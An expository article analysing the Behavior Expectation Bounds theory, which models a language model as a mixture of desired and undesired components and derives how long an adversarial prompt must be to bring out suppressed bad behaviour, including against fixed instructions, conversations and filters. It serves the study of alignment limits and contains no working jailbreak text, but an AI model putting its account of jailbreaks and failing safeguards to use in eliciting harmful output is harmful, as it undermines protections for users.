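# Splitting a language model's behaviour into desired and undesired components

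## Model behaviour as a probability distribution, and what a mixture is

A language model assigns probabilities to texts. A weighted average of probability distributions is also a probability distribution, so a theorist can write a model's behaviour as the sum of a large well-behaved part and a small ill-behaved part, and work out how a user's input changes the balance between them. Several research groups have used such decompositions to study alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people want. Their central claim is that if training shrinks the ill-behaved part without removing it, the right input can make the model behave badly again. This claim rests on elementary probability theory and on much less elementary assumptions about what the parts are like.

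### From the next word to the whole text

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a textbook, define a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. More exactly it predicts the next token, a word or a piece of a word, by giving a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Multiplying these predictions along a text yields the probability of the whole text:

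P(x₁x₂…xₙ) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(xₙ | x₁…xₙ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given". To generate text, a program draws a token at random according to the predicted probabilities, appends it and repeats. *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models* (2022) shows by example that the probabilities of all finite texts can add up to less than 1, because with some next-token predictors, generation may never end. Capping the length of texts removes this problem.

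A prompt is the text that a user supplies. It changes only the context from which the model predicts, not the model's weights (the numbers that determine its predictions). After a prompt s\*, the continuation s follows the conditional distribution P(s | s\*), which equals the probability of s\* followed by s, divided by the probability of s\*. Jurafsky and Martin call it in-context learning when a prompt, typically one containing worked examples, improves the model's performance without changing its weights.

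A model's weights come from training. In pretraining, developers adjust the weights until the model predicts a very large body of text well, which produces a base model. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, more selective set of texts, such as instructions paired with suitable responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers turn people's preferences between answers into a numerical reward and adjust the weights to make high-reward answers more likely. A base model trained further with such methods to be helpful and harmless is called an aligned model.

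### Scores and components

To reason about good and bad conduct one needs numbers for it. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, posit for each kind of behaviour, such as politeness, a behaviour score B(s) between −1 (very bad) and +1 (very good) for every text s. The behaviour expectation of a model is then the average score of the texts it produces:

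B(P) = average of B(s) over texts s from P

With a prompt s\*, the expected score is an average over texts drawn from P(· | s\*) instead. Wolf and colleagues score single sentences, so their expected score describes the next sentence rather than a long answer. They also assume the true scores are given, but acknowledge that real scoring is more ambiguous.

An average hides a good deal. A behaviour expectation of 0.9 fits a model that is always fairly polite, and equally a model that is perfectly polite 95% of the time and vile for the remaining 5%. A mixture keeps these cases apart. It is a distribution that one writes as a weighted sum of others, its components, and with two components it looks like this:

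P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

Here P₋ is the undesired component, P₊ is the desired component, and α is the prior weight, meaning the share of P₋ before the model has any prompt. Sampling from the mixture is equivalent to choosing P₋ with probability α, or P₊ otherwise, and then drawing the entire text from the chosen component. Wolf and colleagues motivate the mixture by considering the sources of the training data. If source i contributes a share wᵢ and has its own distribution Pᵢ, then P is the weighted sum of all the Pᵢ. Grouping the ill-behaved sources separately from the rest, and rescaling the weights within each group to sum to 1, gives the two components, with α equal to the total share of the ill-behaved sources.

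The model's behaviour expectation is the weighted average of its components' expectations, B(P) = αB(P₋) + (1 − α)B(P₊). Suppose that P₋ has a behaviour expectation of −0.8, P₊ has one of +0.9, and α is 0.001. The model as a whole then scores about 0.898 and would be hard to distinguish from P₊ alone in a test without prompts.

### How a prompt shifts the weights

The probability that the coin picks P₋ and that P₋ then writes s\* is αP₋(s\*). For P₊ it is (1 − α)P₊(s\*). By Bayes' rule, the posterior weight w of the undesired component, its share once the prompt is there, is the first product divided by the sum of both. Dividing w by 1 − w cancels that sum, and what remains is the reweighting rule:

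w / (1 − w) = α / (1 − α) × P₋(s\*) / P₊(s\*)

After a prompt s\*, the posterior odds of the two components equal their prior odds times the ratio of the probabilities they assign to s\*. The continuation s then follows the mixture wP₋(s | s\*) + (1 − w)P₊(s | s\*), where w is the posterior weight of P₋. *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) gives the same rule for any number of components.

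This example again uses α = 0.001, with a prompt in which each sentence, given the sentences before it, is ten times as likely under P₋ as under P₊. The odds of P₋ to P₊ start at 1 to 999 and grow tenfold with each sentence. The last column assumes that the two components' behaviour expectations stay at −0.8 and +0.9 throughout.

| Sentences in the prompt | Odds of P₋ to P₊ | Posterior weight of P₋ | Behaviour expectation |
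| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 : 999 | 0.001 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 10 : 999 | 0.01 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 100 : 999 | 0.09 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 1,000 : 999 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 10,000 : 999 | 0.91 | −0.65 |
| 5 | 100,000 : 999 | 0.99 | −0.78 |

After two sentences the model's behaviour still looks tolerable, and after five it is almost the same as P₋. Each sentence changes the odds only through the ratio of its probabilities under the two components. A sentence that is equally likely under both leaves the odds unchanged, however unpleasant its content, and a sentence ten times likelier under P₊ moves them back one row in the table. Lowering α to one in a million would postpone the halfway point from three sentences to six. If α is exactly zero, the odds stay at zero whatever the prompt. The misalignment theorem of Wolf and colleagues builds on this difference between a small α and an α of zero.

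Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition: each sentence adds the logarithm of its ratio to the log-odds, here ln 10 ≈ 2.30. For a prompt that P₋ itself writes, the average amount added is the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence of P₋ from P₊:

KL(P₋ ‖ P₊) = average of ln [P₋(s) / P₊(s)] over texts s from P₋

Suppose P₋ writes a rude sentence half the time and P₊ does so 5% of the time, independently of what came before. A rude sentence multiplies the odds of P₋ against P₊ by ten, and a polite one roughly halves them, since 0.5 / 0.95 ≈ 0.53. If the components differ only in how often they are rude, KL(P₋ ‖ P₊) per sentence is 0.5 × 2.30 − 0.5 × 0.64 ≈ 0.83. The log-odds have to rise by ln 999 ≈ 6.9 to reach even odds, which takes a little over eight sentences on average when they are sampled from P₋, but only three when they are all rude. Swapping the arguments changes the divergence,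 because KL(P₊ ‖ P₋) averages over texts from P₊ and is about 0.49 per sentence. Wolf and colleagues call a lower bound on the per-sentence divergence of P₋ from P₊ the distinguishability, written β.

All this depends on the mixture being over whole texts. The coin is tossed once per text, so each further sentence is evidence about how it landed. If it were tossed again before every sentence, always with the same odds, earlier sentences would carry no information about the next toss, and a weight of α = 0.001 would stay at 0.001 after any prompt.

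### Where the idea came from

The idea that a prompt is evidence about a hidden source predates its use in alignment. The survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) credits Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) with being the first to interpret in-context learning this way, in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. In their setting, every training document has a hidden concept, such as the usual layout of an encyclopedia biography. The concept determines a hidden Markov model, a random process that emits tokens as it moves between unseen states. A prompt consists of examples that share one concept, but the joins between them are unnatural, since no real biography jumps from one person's nationality to the next person's name. Xie and colleagues proved that the predictions still approach the best possible accuracy as the number of examples grows, provided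 that the KL divergence within each example exceeds the error from these joins.

They also trained small networks on artificial documents from five such concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples in the prompt, but stayed flat when all the training documents came from one concept. In-context learning also failed when the prompt came from a concept absent from training. In that experiment, at least, a prompt could select among the components learned in training but could not add a new one.

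*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) uses authors instead of concepts. In its toy encyclopedia, type-A authors believe one set of propositions, type-B authors believe another, and type-O authors believe both sets. Each article has a single author. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 of these articles without author labels. Of the articles it then generated, 31% were consistent with a type-A author, 33% with a type-B author and the remaining 36% only with a type-O author, close to the equal thirds in the training data. A linear classifier could identify the author's type from the network's internal state at the fifth token with 98% accuracy. Andreas argued that web text is likewise incoherent as a whole but mostly coherent within a document, and hard to predict without some estimate of who is writing. The persona picture, in which a model can write as many different characters,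 develops the same idea.

In *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025) use the training objective to derive why a model learns to infer a text's source from its context. The expected loss on a text is a sum with one term per token, and each term is smallest when the prediction matches the true conditional probability at that position. If each training text comes from one of several sources, matching those probabilities requires using the context to narrow down the source. Their toy case has two sources, one about Harry Potter and one about Willy Wonka.

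Real networks may only approximate this ideal. In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on puzzles with a known correct posterior. On puzzles that require eliminating hypotheses or tracking a hidden state, the uncertainty of the networks' predictions matched the correct value to within a thousandth to a ten-thousandth of a bit. They note that natural language has no known correct posterior for such a comparison. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) warns against treating the result of Xie and colleagues as a theorem about arbitrary prompts, and *AutoElicit* (2024) reports evidence from other researchers that large models violate a condition that Bayesian learning must satisfy when the order of the examples carries no information.

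The reweighting rule holds despite the negative evidence, because it is an identity that applies to any distribution written as a mixture, whatever happens inside the network. But the evidence does cast doubt on whether a real model's components are as tidy as the ones in these theories.

### A split always exists and is never unique

Xie et al. and Andreas knew the components because they built the data. Nobody has a list of the components of a real model, and P alone does not determine one.

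Finding some split is easy. Choose any property that some but not all of the model's texts have, such as a first sentence that scores below zero. Let P₋ be the model's distribution over the texts with the property, P₊ its distribution over the others, and α the probability of the property. The mixture equation then holds exactly, but it proves very little, because a high weight on P₋ need not lead to bad behaviour. Suppose a model opens with a rude sentence once in a thousand texts and always apologises in the next sentence. A prompt with a rude opening raises the posterior weight of this P₋ to 1, but the model then apologises. Inferring bad behaviour from a high weight requires assuming that P₋ stays bad whatever text comes before. Wolf and colleagues do assume this, by requiring the behaviour expectation of their P₋ to be at most some negative number γ after every prompt.

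Even with P₋ fixed, the weights remain open. Statisticians know the difficulty from the task of estimating what share of a sample belongs to a known class, and *Rethinking Class-Prior Estimation for Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2020) gives a short formula for it. Take a slice δ, smaller than α, away from the undesired component and count it as part of the desired one:

P = (α − δ)P₋ + (1 − α + δ)P₊′, where P₊′ = [(1 − α)P₊ + δP₋] / (1 − α + δ)

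With α = 0.001 and δ = 0.0009, the prior weight of P₋ falls to 0.0001. Its posterior weight after any prompt is now a tenth of what it was, so it can never exceed 0.1. But the model has not changed, so it still behaves as badly as before after the five sentences of the table. The bad behaviour is now in P₊′, which produces it under that prompt. A small α therefore doesn't indicate safety unless both components have been specified.

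The usual remedy is to assume irreducibility, meaning that P₊ contains no share of P₋. As *Mixture Proportion Estimation Beyond Irreducibility* (2023) explains, α is then unique and equals the smallest value of P(s) / P₋(s) over all texts. *Nonparametric semi-supervised learning of class proportions* (2016) uses the largest possible share by convention. The distinguishability assumption of Wolf and colleagues also rules out the rearrangement with δ. If sentences from P₋ keep providing evidence at an average rate of at least β, P₋ / P₊ grows without limit along some texts, whereas P₋ / P₊′ in the example cannot exceed about 1,111.

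That fixes α for a given P₋ but does not determine P₋ itself. A theorist who cares about deception will choose a different P₋, with a different α and β, from one who cares about rudeness. Newer work on also recovering the components, such as *Identifiability and Estimation for Unlabeled Finite Mixtures under Marginal Independence* (2026), still needs assumptions like irreducibility. That paper includes a two-component example in which one of its assumptions alone is not enough. Wolf and colleagues acknowledge that there is no natural way to extract the components from an actual language model, and they took their measurements on separately fine-tuned models that served as proxies.

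## Behavior Expectation Bounds: why a suppressed component can return

By the reweighting rule, a prompt can raise the weight of the undesired component, but the rule does not establish whether a given model has a prompt that raises it far enough. Wolf and colleagues' theory, Behavior Expectation Bounds, gives conditions under which such a prompt always exists. The first version dates from April 2023, and the final version appeared in 2024 at ICML, a machine-learning conference.

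### The conditions

The theory needs P₋ to keep revealing itself as a text grows. Take n sentences sampled from P₋, give them to both components as a prompt, and compare the two distributions over the next sentence. P₋ is β-distinguishable from P₊ if the KL divergence between these distributions, averaged over such prompts, exceeds β for every n:

average of KL(P₋(· | s) ‖ P₊(· | s)) over n-sentence texts s from P₋ > β, for n = 0, 1, 2, …

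The April 2023 preprint by Wolf and colleagues used a stricter definition, which required a divergence above β after every possible prompt. Two language models could hardly meet this requirement, since both would continue a prompt that stops halfway through the alphabet in the same way. The later definition averages over text from P₋, so it allows such exceptions.

A behaviour is α,β,γ-negatively distinguishable in a model P if the model has a split P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊ with these properties:

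- α is greater than zero.
- P₋ is β-distinguishable from P₊.
- After every possible prompt, the behaviour expectation of P₋ is at most γ, a fixed negative number no lower than −1.

The condition on γ covers polite prompts and recipes as well as abuse.

### The theorem and its proof

Theorem 1 says that if a behaviour is α,β,γ-negatively distinguishable in a model, then for every ε > 0 there is a prompt after which the model's behaviour expectation is below γ + ε. A prompt of this many sentences is enough:

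(1/β)(ln 1/α + ln 1/ε + ln 4)

The proof first shows that evidence for P₋ over P₊ accumulates over the sentences of a text drawn from P₋. Each sentence adds one term to the text's log-ratio ln [P₋(s) / P₊(s)]. By β-distinguishability, each term averages more than β over texts from P₋, so the log-ratio of a k-sentence text averages more than kβ. At least one such text must have a log-ratio at or above this average, and therefore above kβ. The proof uses this text as the misaligning prompt s\*.

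The next step is to show that the mixture converges to P₋ as the prompt gets longer. By the reweighting rule, the odds of P₊ to P₋ after the prompt are (1 − α)/α times P₊(s\*)/P₋(s\*), and this product is less than e^(−kβ)/α. The posterior weight of P₊ is at most these odds, so it is also less than e^(−kβ)/α. Each further sentence divides this bound by e^β, while the factor 1/α stays fixed.

After the prompt, the model's behaviour expectation is a weighted average of the two components' expectations, which differ by at most 2 because scores run from −1 to +1. The model's expectation can therefore exceed that of P₋ by at most twice the posterior weight of P₊, and hence by less than 2e^(−kβ)/α. At the length in the theorem, e^(−kβ) equals αε/4, so the excess is below ε/2. Since the expectation of P₋ is at most γ after every prompt, the model's expectation is below γ + ε. The excess only needs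 to be below ε, so ln 2 could replace ln 4 in the formula. Wolf and colleagues reach the same bound by a slightly longer argument, adapted from earlier work by three of them on in-context learning.

Suppose ln 1/α = 18, which makes α about one in 66 million. With β = 6, a typical sentence from P₋ is about 400 times as likely under P₋ as under P₊. For ε = 0.1, the formula gives (18 + 2.3 + 1.4)/6 ≈ 3.6, so four sentences are enough. They raise the odds of P₋ to P₊ from about 1:66,000,000 to at least 400:1.

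| Prior weight α | ln 1/α | β | ε | Sufficient length in sentences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 66 million | 18 | 6 | 0.1 | 3.6 |
| 1 in 4.3 quadrillion | 36 | 6 | 0.1 | 6.6 |
| 1 in 66 million | 18 | 6 | 0.01 | 4.0 |
| 1 in 66 million | 18 | 12 | 0.1 | 1.8 |
| 1 in 4.3 quadrillion | 36 | 12 | 0.1 | 3.3 |

If the undesired component becomes another 66 million times rarer, an attacker needs only three more sentences, because the required prompt length grows with the logarithm of 1/α. The formula has no finite value at α = 0. Wolf and colleagues therefore claim that lowering α without reaching zero is not safe.

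In the last row of the table, training squares α but also doubles β, and the sufficient prompt comes out slightly shorter than before training. Wolf and colleagues presented this possibility in their preprint under a heading saying that RLHF can make things worse. In the final version, they leave it as an open conjecture that RLHF has this effect. The formula shows only that the prompt would get shorter if β rose enough, and whether β rises has to be measured.

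All these lengths are upper bounds, because the proof uses a text with an average amount of evidence. A text with more evidence, like the all-rude prompt in the earlier example of rude and polite sentences, may be shorter.

The theorem is also weaker than some descriptions of it. It shows that a prompt can bring the model's expected score down to about γ, which may be only slightly negative. For example, a component whose sentences score −1 55% of the time and +1 the rest of the time has an expected score of −0.1, so it satisfies the condition with γ = −0.1. The preprint nevertheless stated informally that a model with some probability of negative behaviour will show it "with probability 1" after a suitable prompt. Its abstract also claimed a proof for any behaviour of finite probability. The ICML abstract qualifies this claim with "within the limits of this framework".

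### How common the prompts are

Theorem 1 guarantees a single prompt, which might be a needle in a haystack. In an appendix, Wolf and colleagues prove a stronger result, Theorem 5, according to which most sufficiently long texts from P₋ will do. It needs one more assumption, σ-similarity: over n sentences from P₋, the variance of the log-ratio must stay below nσ². This limits how erratic the evidence can be. For any tolerated failure probability δ, a text sampled from P₋ brings the model's expectation below γ + ε with probability at least 1 − δ if its length in sentences exceeds both of these numbers:

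(2/β)(ln 1/α + ln 1/ε + ln 4) and 4σ²/(β²δ)

The mean log-ratio of an n-sentence text grows in proportion to n, but its standard deviation grows at most with the square root of n, so a long text is unlikely to fall far short of the mean. Cantelli's inequality, which bounds the chance that a quantity falls far below its mean, shows that beyond 4σ²/(β²δ) sentences the log-ratio is below half of nβ with probability at most δ. Half of nβ is still enough if the text is twice as long as in Theorem 1, which explains the factor of 2.

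With the earlier numbers and σ = 3, the doubled length is 7.2 sentences and the other requirement is 1/δ sentences. Ten sentences are therefore enough to guarantee a failure probability of at most 10%, but guaranteeing 1% takes a hundred. The requirement rises this steeply because Cantelli's inequality uses only the mean and the variance. If the sentences' log-ratios were independent and bounded, the failure probability would fall exponentially with length.

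"Most" means most texts from P₋, and a person who asks an ordinary question is not sampling from P₋. An attacker needs such text, but nobody can extract P₋ from a real model. Wolf and colleagues answer that any prompt will work if it is far more likely under P₋ than under P₊, by a factor well above (1 − α)/α, and that a proxy component can supply such prompts in practice. This depends on how well the proxy imitates P₋, which they tested in experiments on Llama 2.

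The evidence can also arrive at a decreasing rate. In another appendix, Wolf and colleagues let the KL divergence shrink as the text s grows, provided that it stays above β/|s|^η, where |s| is the number of sentences and η is between 0 and 1. The accumulated evidence then grows without bound, roughly as n^(1−η), so a misaligning prompt still exists. It may have to be much longer. The next table gives the lengths for β = 6 and ε = 0.1, rounded up to whole sentences.

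| Average evidence from the k-th sentence | Sentences if ln 1/α = 18 | Sentences if ln 1/α = 36 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 (constant) | 4 | 7 |
| 6/√k | 6 | 16 |
| 6/k | 21 | 419 |
| 6, 3, 1.5, … (halving) | no guarantee | no guarantee |

The row for 6/k is the case η = 1, which is just outside the range in the appendix, but its sum also grows without limit. When the evidence halves with each sentence, its total stays below 12 on average, less than the 18 that P₋ needs to draw level with P₊. P₋ can therefore draw level for every α, however small, only if the sum grows without limit. Lowering α is a weak defence when the evidence per sentence is constant, because the required length grows only as the logarithm of 1/α, but a strong one when the evidence falls as 1/k, because the length then grows as a power of 1/α.

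### Can a component stay bad after every prompt?

The argument depends heavily on the condition on γ, which excludes, for instance, the earlier model that always apologises after a rude opening. Wolf and colleagues do not defend this condition in their discussion of limitations.

However, the proof uses the condition only once, for the misaligning prompt, which comes from P₋. So it doesn't matter how P₋ would continue a text it would never have begun, such as a sermon or a recipe. σ-similarity weakens the requirement further, so that P₋ only has to stay bad after most of its own long texts. A source of rude forum posts might well meet this requirement, even if it would turn polite after a polite opening.

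Even the reduced requirement is substantial, because intermittent bad behaviour doesn't meet it, however frequent. If P₋ continues badly after whatever it has written so far, the average score along a very long text from P₋ settles at or below γ. Since P₋ makes up a share α of the model, the unprompted model must have a probability of at least α of behaving badly for as long as it keeps writing.

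Suppose a model writes as one of two characters and can change character before each sentence. It switches from the good character to the bad one with probability 0.001, and back with probability 0.1. The good character's sentences score +0.9 on average, and the bad character's score −0.8. Every sufficiently long text returns to the good character, so no component with a fixed weight stays bad indefinitely, and Theorem 1 does not apply. But a prompt full of bad sentences can make it almost certain that the bad character wrote the last one. The next sentence then comes from the bad character with a probability close to 0.9, and its expected score is about −0.63. A user can therefore misalign the model quite badly even though it violates the theorem's assumptions and recovers without further prompting.

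### Where the split comes from

Wolf and colleagues defend the mixture by sorting the training sources into a worse and a better group. This sorting does not show that the worse group satisfies the conditions on β and γ that the theorem requires.

A prompt also changes the weights of the sources inside each group. If every source in the worse group, P₋, has an expected score of at most γ after every prompt, then so does the group, because its expected score is a weighted average of theirs. But if one of the sources is only occasionally bad, a prompt may shift most of the group's weight to that source, and P₋ as a whole will then behave well.

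The choice of split also affects the length of the prompt. Each split that meets the conditions gives a sufficient length, and the attacker can use the shortest. The preprint applied this idea to a mixture of many personas, one of which was ill-behaved and distinguishable from all the others. It used a stricter definition of distinguishability, which required each further sentence from the persona to add, on average, more than β to its log-ratio against every other persona, whatever evidence came before. Eliciting bad behaviour through a persona can then take fewer sentences than eliciting it directly. For example, a persona with ln 1/α = 24 and β = 12 is four hundred times rarer than the component in the first row of the earlier table, but 2.3 sentences are enough to bring it out, compared with 3.6 for that component. The final version omits these persona results.

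Another difficulty is that the theory is mainly about aligned models, while the argument from training sources fits base models best. Training for good conduct can change the components as well as their weights. A common form of RLHF maximises reward minus a penalty for KL divergence from the starting model. Its ideal solution multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(r/λ), where r is the answer's reward and λ is the strength of the penalty, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. If the starting model was a mixture, the trained model is too, and finite rewards cannot reduce the weight of P₋ to zero. But good answers also become more likely relative to bad ones within P₋. If P₋ used to give bad answers 90% of the time, and the multiplier for a good answer is 148 times that for a bad one, the new P₋ gives good answers 94% of the time. Even if the weight of the new P₋ then approaches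 1, the model gives bad answers in at most about 6% of cases.

Training can therefore leave α above zero and still stop the theorem from applying, by making P₋ too well behaved to meet the condition on γ. This is impossible if the component's answers are always bad, because training then has no good answers to favour. Which case is closer to a real model depends on how consistently bad its worst component's answers are, which the theorem takes as given.

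*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) characterises a different limit, the highest reward that alignment can reach for a given KL divergence. In its tests on safety and summarisation data, generating several answers and keeping the best one came close to that limit. A model at this limit has a high reward on average, but it may still behave very badly after some prompts.

### Finite context windows

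A real model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. Wolf and colleagues say in a footnote that one can replace the set of all texts with the set of texts that fit in the window. Theorem 1 still holds if the misaligning prompt also fits. With β = 6, ε = 0.1 and a window of 1,000 sentences, the prompt fits unless ln 1/α exceeds about 5,996, which would require an extremely small weight α.

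Language models normally give every token some probability, however small, so every text that fits into the window has a probability above zero. Any distribution over these texts, even one that produces only vile text, is therefore a component of the model with some positive weight α. Since such a model cannot have an α of exactly zero, removing a component has to mean making α so small that the misaligning prompt would be too long for the window.

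The required prompt can be too long for the context window if the model tosses its coin anew before every sentence. Suppose this model writes a bad sentence with probability 0.001, whatever came before, and its good sentences always differ from its bad ones. In a window of N sentences, the texts that are bad throughout form a component with α = 0.001^N. This component satisfies every condition of the theorem, with β = ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9. But ln 1/α is now 6.9N, so the sufficient length for ε = 0.1 is N + 0.5 sentences, which is half a sentence longer than the window. The theorem therefore guarantees no usable prompt, which is correct because the model's prompts have no effect on what it writes. A small α is dangerous only if it does not shrink in this way as the texts get longer.

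Another possible safeguard is a cap on prompt length, which the preprint lists among its results and the final version mentions as a guardrail "in theory". Theorem 1 cannot justify a cap, because it gives a length that is sufficient for misalignment and does not rule out that shorter prompts also suffice. A safe cap requires a limit on how much evidence a single sentence can supply. The preprint assumes such a limit, c, in its treatment of conversations. Under that assumption, P₋ needs at least about (ln 1/α)/c sentences to reach the same weight as P₊. For ln 1/α = 18 and c = 12, this guarantees safety from takeover by P₋ only for one-sentence prompts, and a cap that low would make a chatbot useless.

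### Scoring one sentence at a time

The theorem concerns the score of the next sentence. Wolf and colleagues reply that the units can be paragraphs instead, with different values for α and β. This is mathematically valid. If a paragraph has five sentences and β is 6 per sentence, β becomes 30 per paragraph and less than one paragraph suffices. But the condition on γ must then hold for paragraphs. A component whose first sentence is always nasty might still write paragraphs that are harmless overall, and many of the harms developers worry about, such as detailed dangerous instructions, exist only in longer answers.

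Even with larger units, the score B(s) depends only on the continuation, not on the prompt, so "Yes, go ahead" gets the same score whether the question was about opening a window or poisoning a neighbour. Most of the proof would still hold if the score took the prompt into account, because the posterior weights do not depend on scores. But the condition on γ would become a claim about how P₋ answers particular requests, and one would have to check it for the prompts that misalign the model.

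### Who wrote the prompt?

The mixture treats the prompt and the continuation as one text from one source. This is reasonable for a base model that continues a web page. If the first half of a forum post is hateful, the second half is likely to be hateful too, because the same person probably wrote both.

In a chat, special markers separate the user's messages from the model's replies. A well-trained assistant can predict that some users will be abusive and still answer them politely. Its P₊ then gives abusive user messages about the same probability as P₋ does, so the ratio of the two probabilities is close to 1 and the odds stay near α to 1 − α however long the user goes on. The components of such a model differ only in the assistant's turns. Evidence would still accumulate at a rate of β over whole conversations from P₋, but it would come from those turns, which the user is not supposed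 to write.

The appendix on limitations doesn't discuss this point either. Wolf and colleagues separate the speakers' turns in their theorem on conversations, but they still assume that an adversarial user's sentences are evidence for P₋. How far that is true varies between models and has to be measured. A model would be closer to the theorem's single source if it learned the roles poorly, or if it treats a long message in someone else's voice as a cue for its own voice.

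Wolf and colleagues cite successful jailbreaks, prompts that get chatbots to ignore their safety training, as a large-scale demonstration of their result. Jailbreaks confirm that misaligning prompts exist for these models, but they are weak evidence that such prompts work by shifting weight towards an ill-behaved component. A prompt can instead succeed by disguising a harmful request so that the model fails to recognise it.

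### Filters and other defences outside the model

Theorem 1 is about a language model with fixed weights whose text reaches the user unchanged. Many deployed systems have other components, such as a separate filter that inspects the prompt, the answer or both, and replaces a bad answer with a refusal. Suppose the posterior weight of P₋ is already close to 1, every answer is bad, and the filter catches 99 in 100 of them. The user then sees one bad answer in a hundred, and a longer prompt of the same kind will not raise that rate, because the weight can barely increase.

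A model and its filter together also define a distribution over texts, so the theorem applies to the combined system if that distribution has a persistently bad component that the filter lets through. A filter prevents this only if it makes one of the theorem's conditions fail for the combined system. Choosing the best of several answers isn't enough, according to a further theorem by Wolf and colleagues, because it adds only a logarithmic term to the length of prompt that suffices to produce bad behaviour.

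The theory also does not cover interventions that alter the model's internal activations while it runs. Wolf and colleagues exclude them because the technique is new and its side effects are unknown, but they regard their theorem as a reason to develop it. If prompts can bring back behaviour that training has only made unlikely, a developer would want a control that acts after the prompt arrives.

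## Fixed instructions, conversations and choosing among several answers

Developers often add safeguards, such as placing a fixed instruction before every user's message, relying on the model's own good replies to keep its later replies good, or generating several answers and returning only the best. Wolf and colleagues extended Theorem 1 to these three cases. In each, the prompt length that suffices to cause misalignment is greater but still finite.

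### Evidence for the desired component

Theorem 1 depends on how quickly text from P₋ adds evidence for P₋. A fixed instruction or a polite reply supplies evidence for P₊ instead, so the extensions also need limits on that evidence:

- β′ is an upper bound on its average rate. Over texts that P₊ writes, the KL divergence of P₊ from P₋ for the next sentence averages less than β′.
- σ limits its variation, as in Theorem 5 but for texts from P₊: after any preceding text, the variance of the log-ratio over n sentences stays below nσ².
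- P₊ is "positive" with respect to P₋ if, after every text, each sentence with a negative score is less likely under P₊ than under P₋.

P₋ must also remain β-distinguishable from P₊ after any text that ends in a badly behaved sentence. Wolf and colleagues require such a sentence because the components differ mainly in one behaviour and might continue a neutral text similarly.

Taken literally, the "positive" condition is very strict. A component that specialises in elaborate abuse may use a mild insult less often than P₊ does, which violates the condition. But the proofs use only one negative sentence at a time, and that sentence needs to be at least as likely under P₋ as under P₊. Such a sentence exists whenever P₋ gives negative sentences a higher total probability than P₊ does.

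### A fixed instruction

Let s₀ be an instruction of |s₀| sentences, sampled from P₊. According to Theorem 2, with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of s₀, a misaligning prompt of this many sentences exists:

(1/β)(ln 1/α + ln 1/ε + ln 4) + (β′/β)|s₀| + (σ/β)√(|s₀|/δ) + 1

The first term is the length from Theorem 1. The instruction raises the log-odds of P₊ by less than β′|s₀| on average, and each of the attacker's sentences lowers them by β, which gives the second term. The square root allows for an instruction that favours P₊ unusually strongly, since by Cantelli's inequality the increase exceeds β′|s₀| by more than σ√(|s₀|/δ) with probability below δ. The last sentence is the badly behaved one that distinguishes the components.

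From experiments with Llama 2, Wolf and colleagues estimated β′/β = 1.5 and σ/β = 0.35. For an instruction of ten sentences and δ = 0.1, the additional length is

1.5 × 10 + 0.35 × √(10/0.1) + 1 = 15 + 3.5 + 1 = 19.5 sentences.

With the earlier values of ln 1/α = 18, β = 6 and ε = 0.1, the sufficient length rises from 3.6 to 23.1 sentences. The estimates are rough. Wolf and colleagues also give ranges of 2 to 3 for β′/β and 0.35 to 1 for σ/β, which would put the additional length between 24.5 and 41 sentences. They measured β′ and σ on texts from the stand-in for P₋, but the theorem defines both on texts from P₊. The two directions of the KL divergence can differ considerably.

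The attacker may need far fewer sentences than this. The bound combines the largest average evidence for P₊ with the smallest average evidence for P₋, and adds a margin for chance variation. With β = 6 and β′ = 9, it covers a ten-sentence instruction that is about e⁹⁰, or 10³⁹, times as likely under P₊ as under P₋. The ratio for a real instruction might be much smaller. For a particular instruction s₀, the proof gives a simpler formula for the additional length, L/β + 1, where L = ln [P₊(s₀) / P₋(s₀)]. If the instruction is 400 times as likely under P₊, L is about 6 and the attacker needs only two more sentences, however long the instruction is. In the Llama 2 experiments, an aligning instruction delayed misalignment by about one sentence.

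Theorem 2, like Theorem 1, gives only a length that is sufficient for the misaligning prompt, so it doesn't show that the prompt "must be linear" in the length of the instruction, as Wolf and colleagues write. A guarantee of protection would require both the cap on evidence per sentence discussed earlier and a lower limit on the evidence that the instruction supplies.

The condition on γ also becomes harder to meet, because P₋ must now behave badly even after a text that begins with an instruction from P₊. The earlier source of rude forum posts fails the condition if it turns polite after a polite opening. The instruction then works by changing how P₋ itself behaves, an effect that the formula does not include.

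### The model's own replies

In a conversation, the model's replies become part of the text it predicts from. Early on, the weight of P₋ is small, so a reply almost certainly comes from P₊. The reply then counts as evidence for P₊, just as a fixed instruction does. In an example from Wolf and colleagues, a model refuses a request for a racist statement, and having that refusal in its context makes it less likely to produce one later.

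Theorem 3 gives the total amount of text that the user needs if the model has replied n times, with |aᵢ| sentences in the i-th reply:

(1/β)(ln 1/α + ln 1/ε + ln 4) + Σᵢ [(β′/β)|aᵢ| + (σ/β)√(n|aᵢ|/δ)] + n

Each reply adds the same terms as an instruction does. The root contains an extra n because the proof divides the permitted failure probability δ equally among the replies. For three replies of four sentences each, with the other values unchanged, the total is 3.6 + 18 + 11.5 + 3 ≈ 36 sentences, or twelve per message. The user could avoid writing almost all of these by putting a four-sentence misaligning prompt into the first message. The replies therefore offer protection mainly when each message is too short to misalign the model by itself.

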